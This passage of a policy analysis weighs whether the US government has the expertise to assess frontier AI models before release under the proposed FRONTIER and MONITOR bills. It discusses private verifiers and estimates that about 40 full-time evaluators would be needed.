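The hardest objection to answer is that the government may lack the expertise to make any of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for assessment before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An agency with too few experts will either delay every model or approve models it does not understand.

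The July FRONTIER bill would give most of the work to an Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates that official's office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that paying CAISI to run the tests would not be enough, because the tests don't exist yet. Several competing verifiers might invent better tests than a single agency would. But the Under Secretary would still need experts to judge each verifier's methods before licensing it.

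The other answer is for the government to hire the experts, and it may need fairly few. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent. If each developer released six important models a year, and each model took a team of eight two months to assess, the government would need 40 full-time evaluators. The European AI Office had about that many in its evaluation unit when the office's enforcement powers took effect. Paying evaluators enough to turn down jobs at the five companies might be harder than funding the posts.
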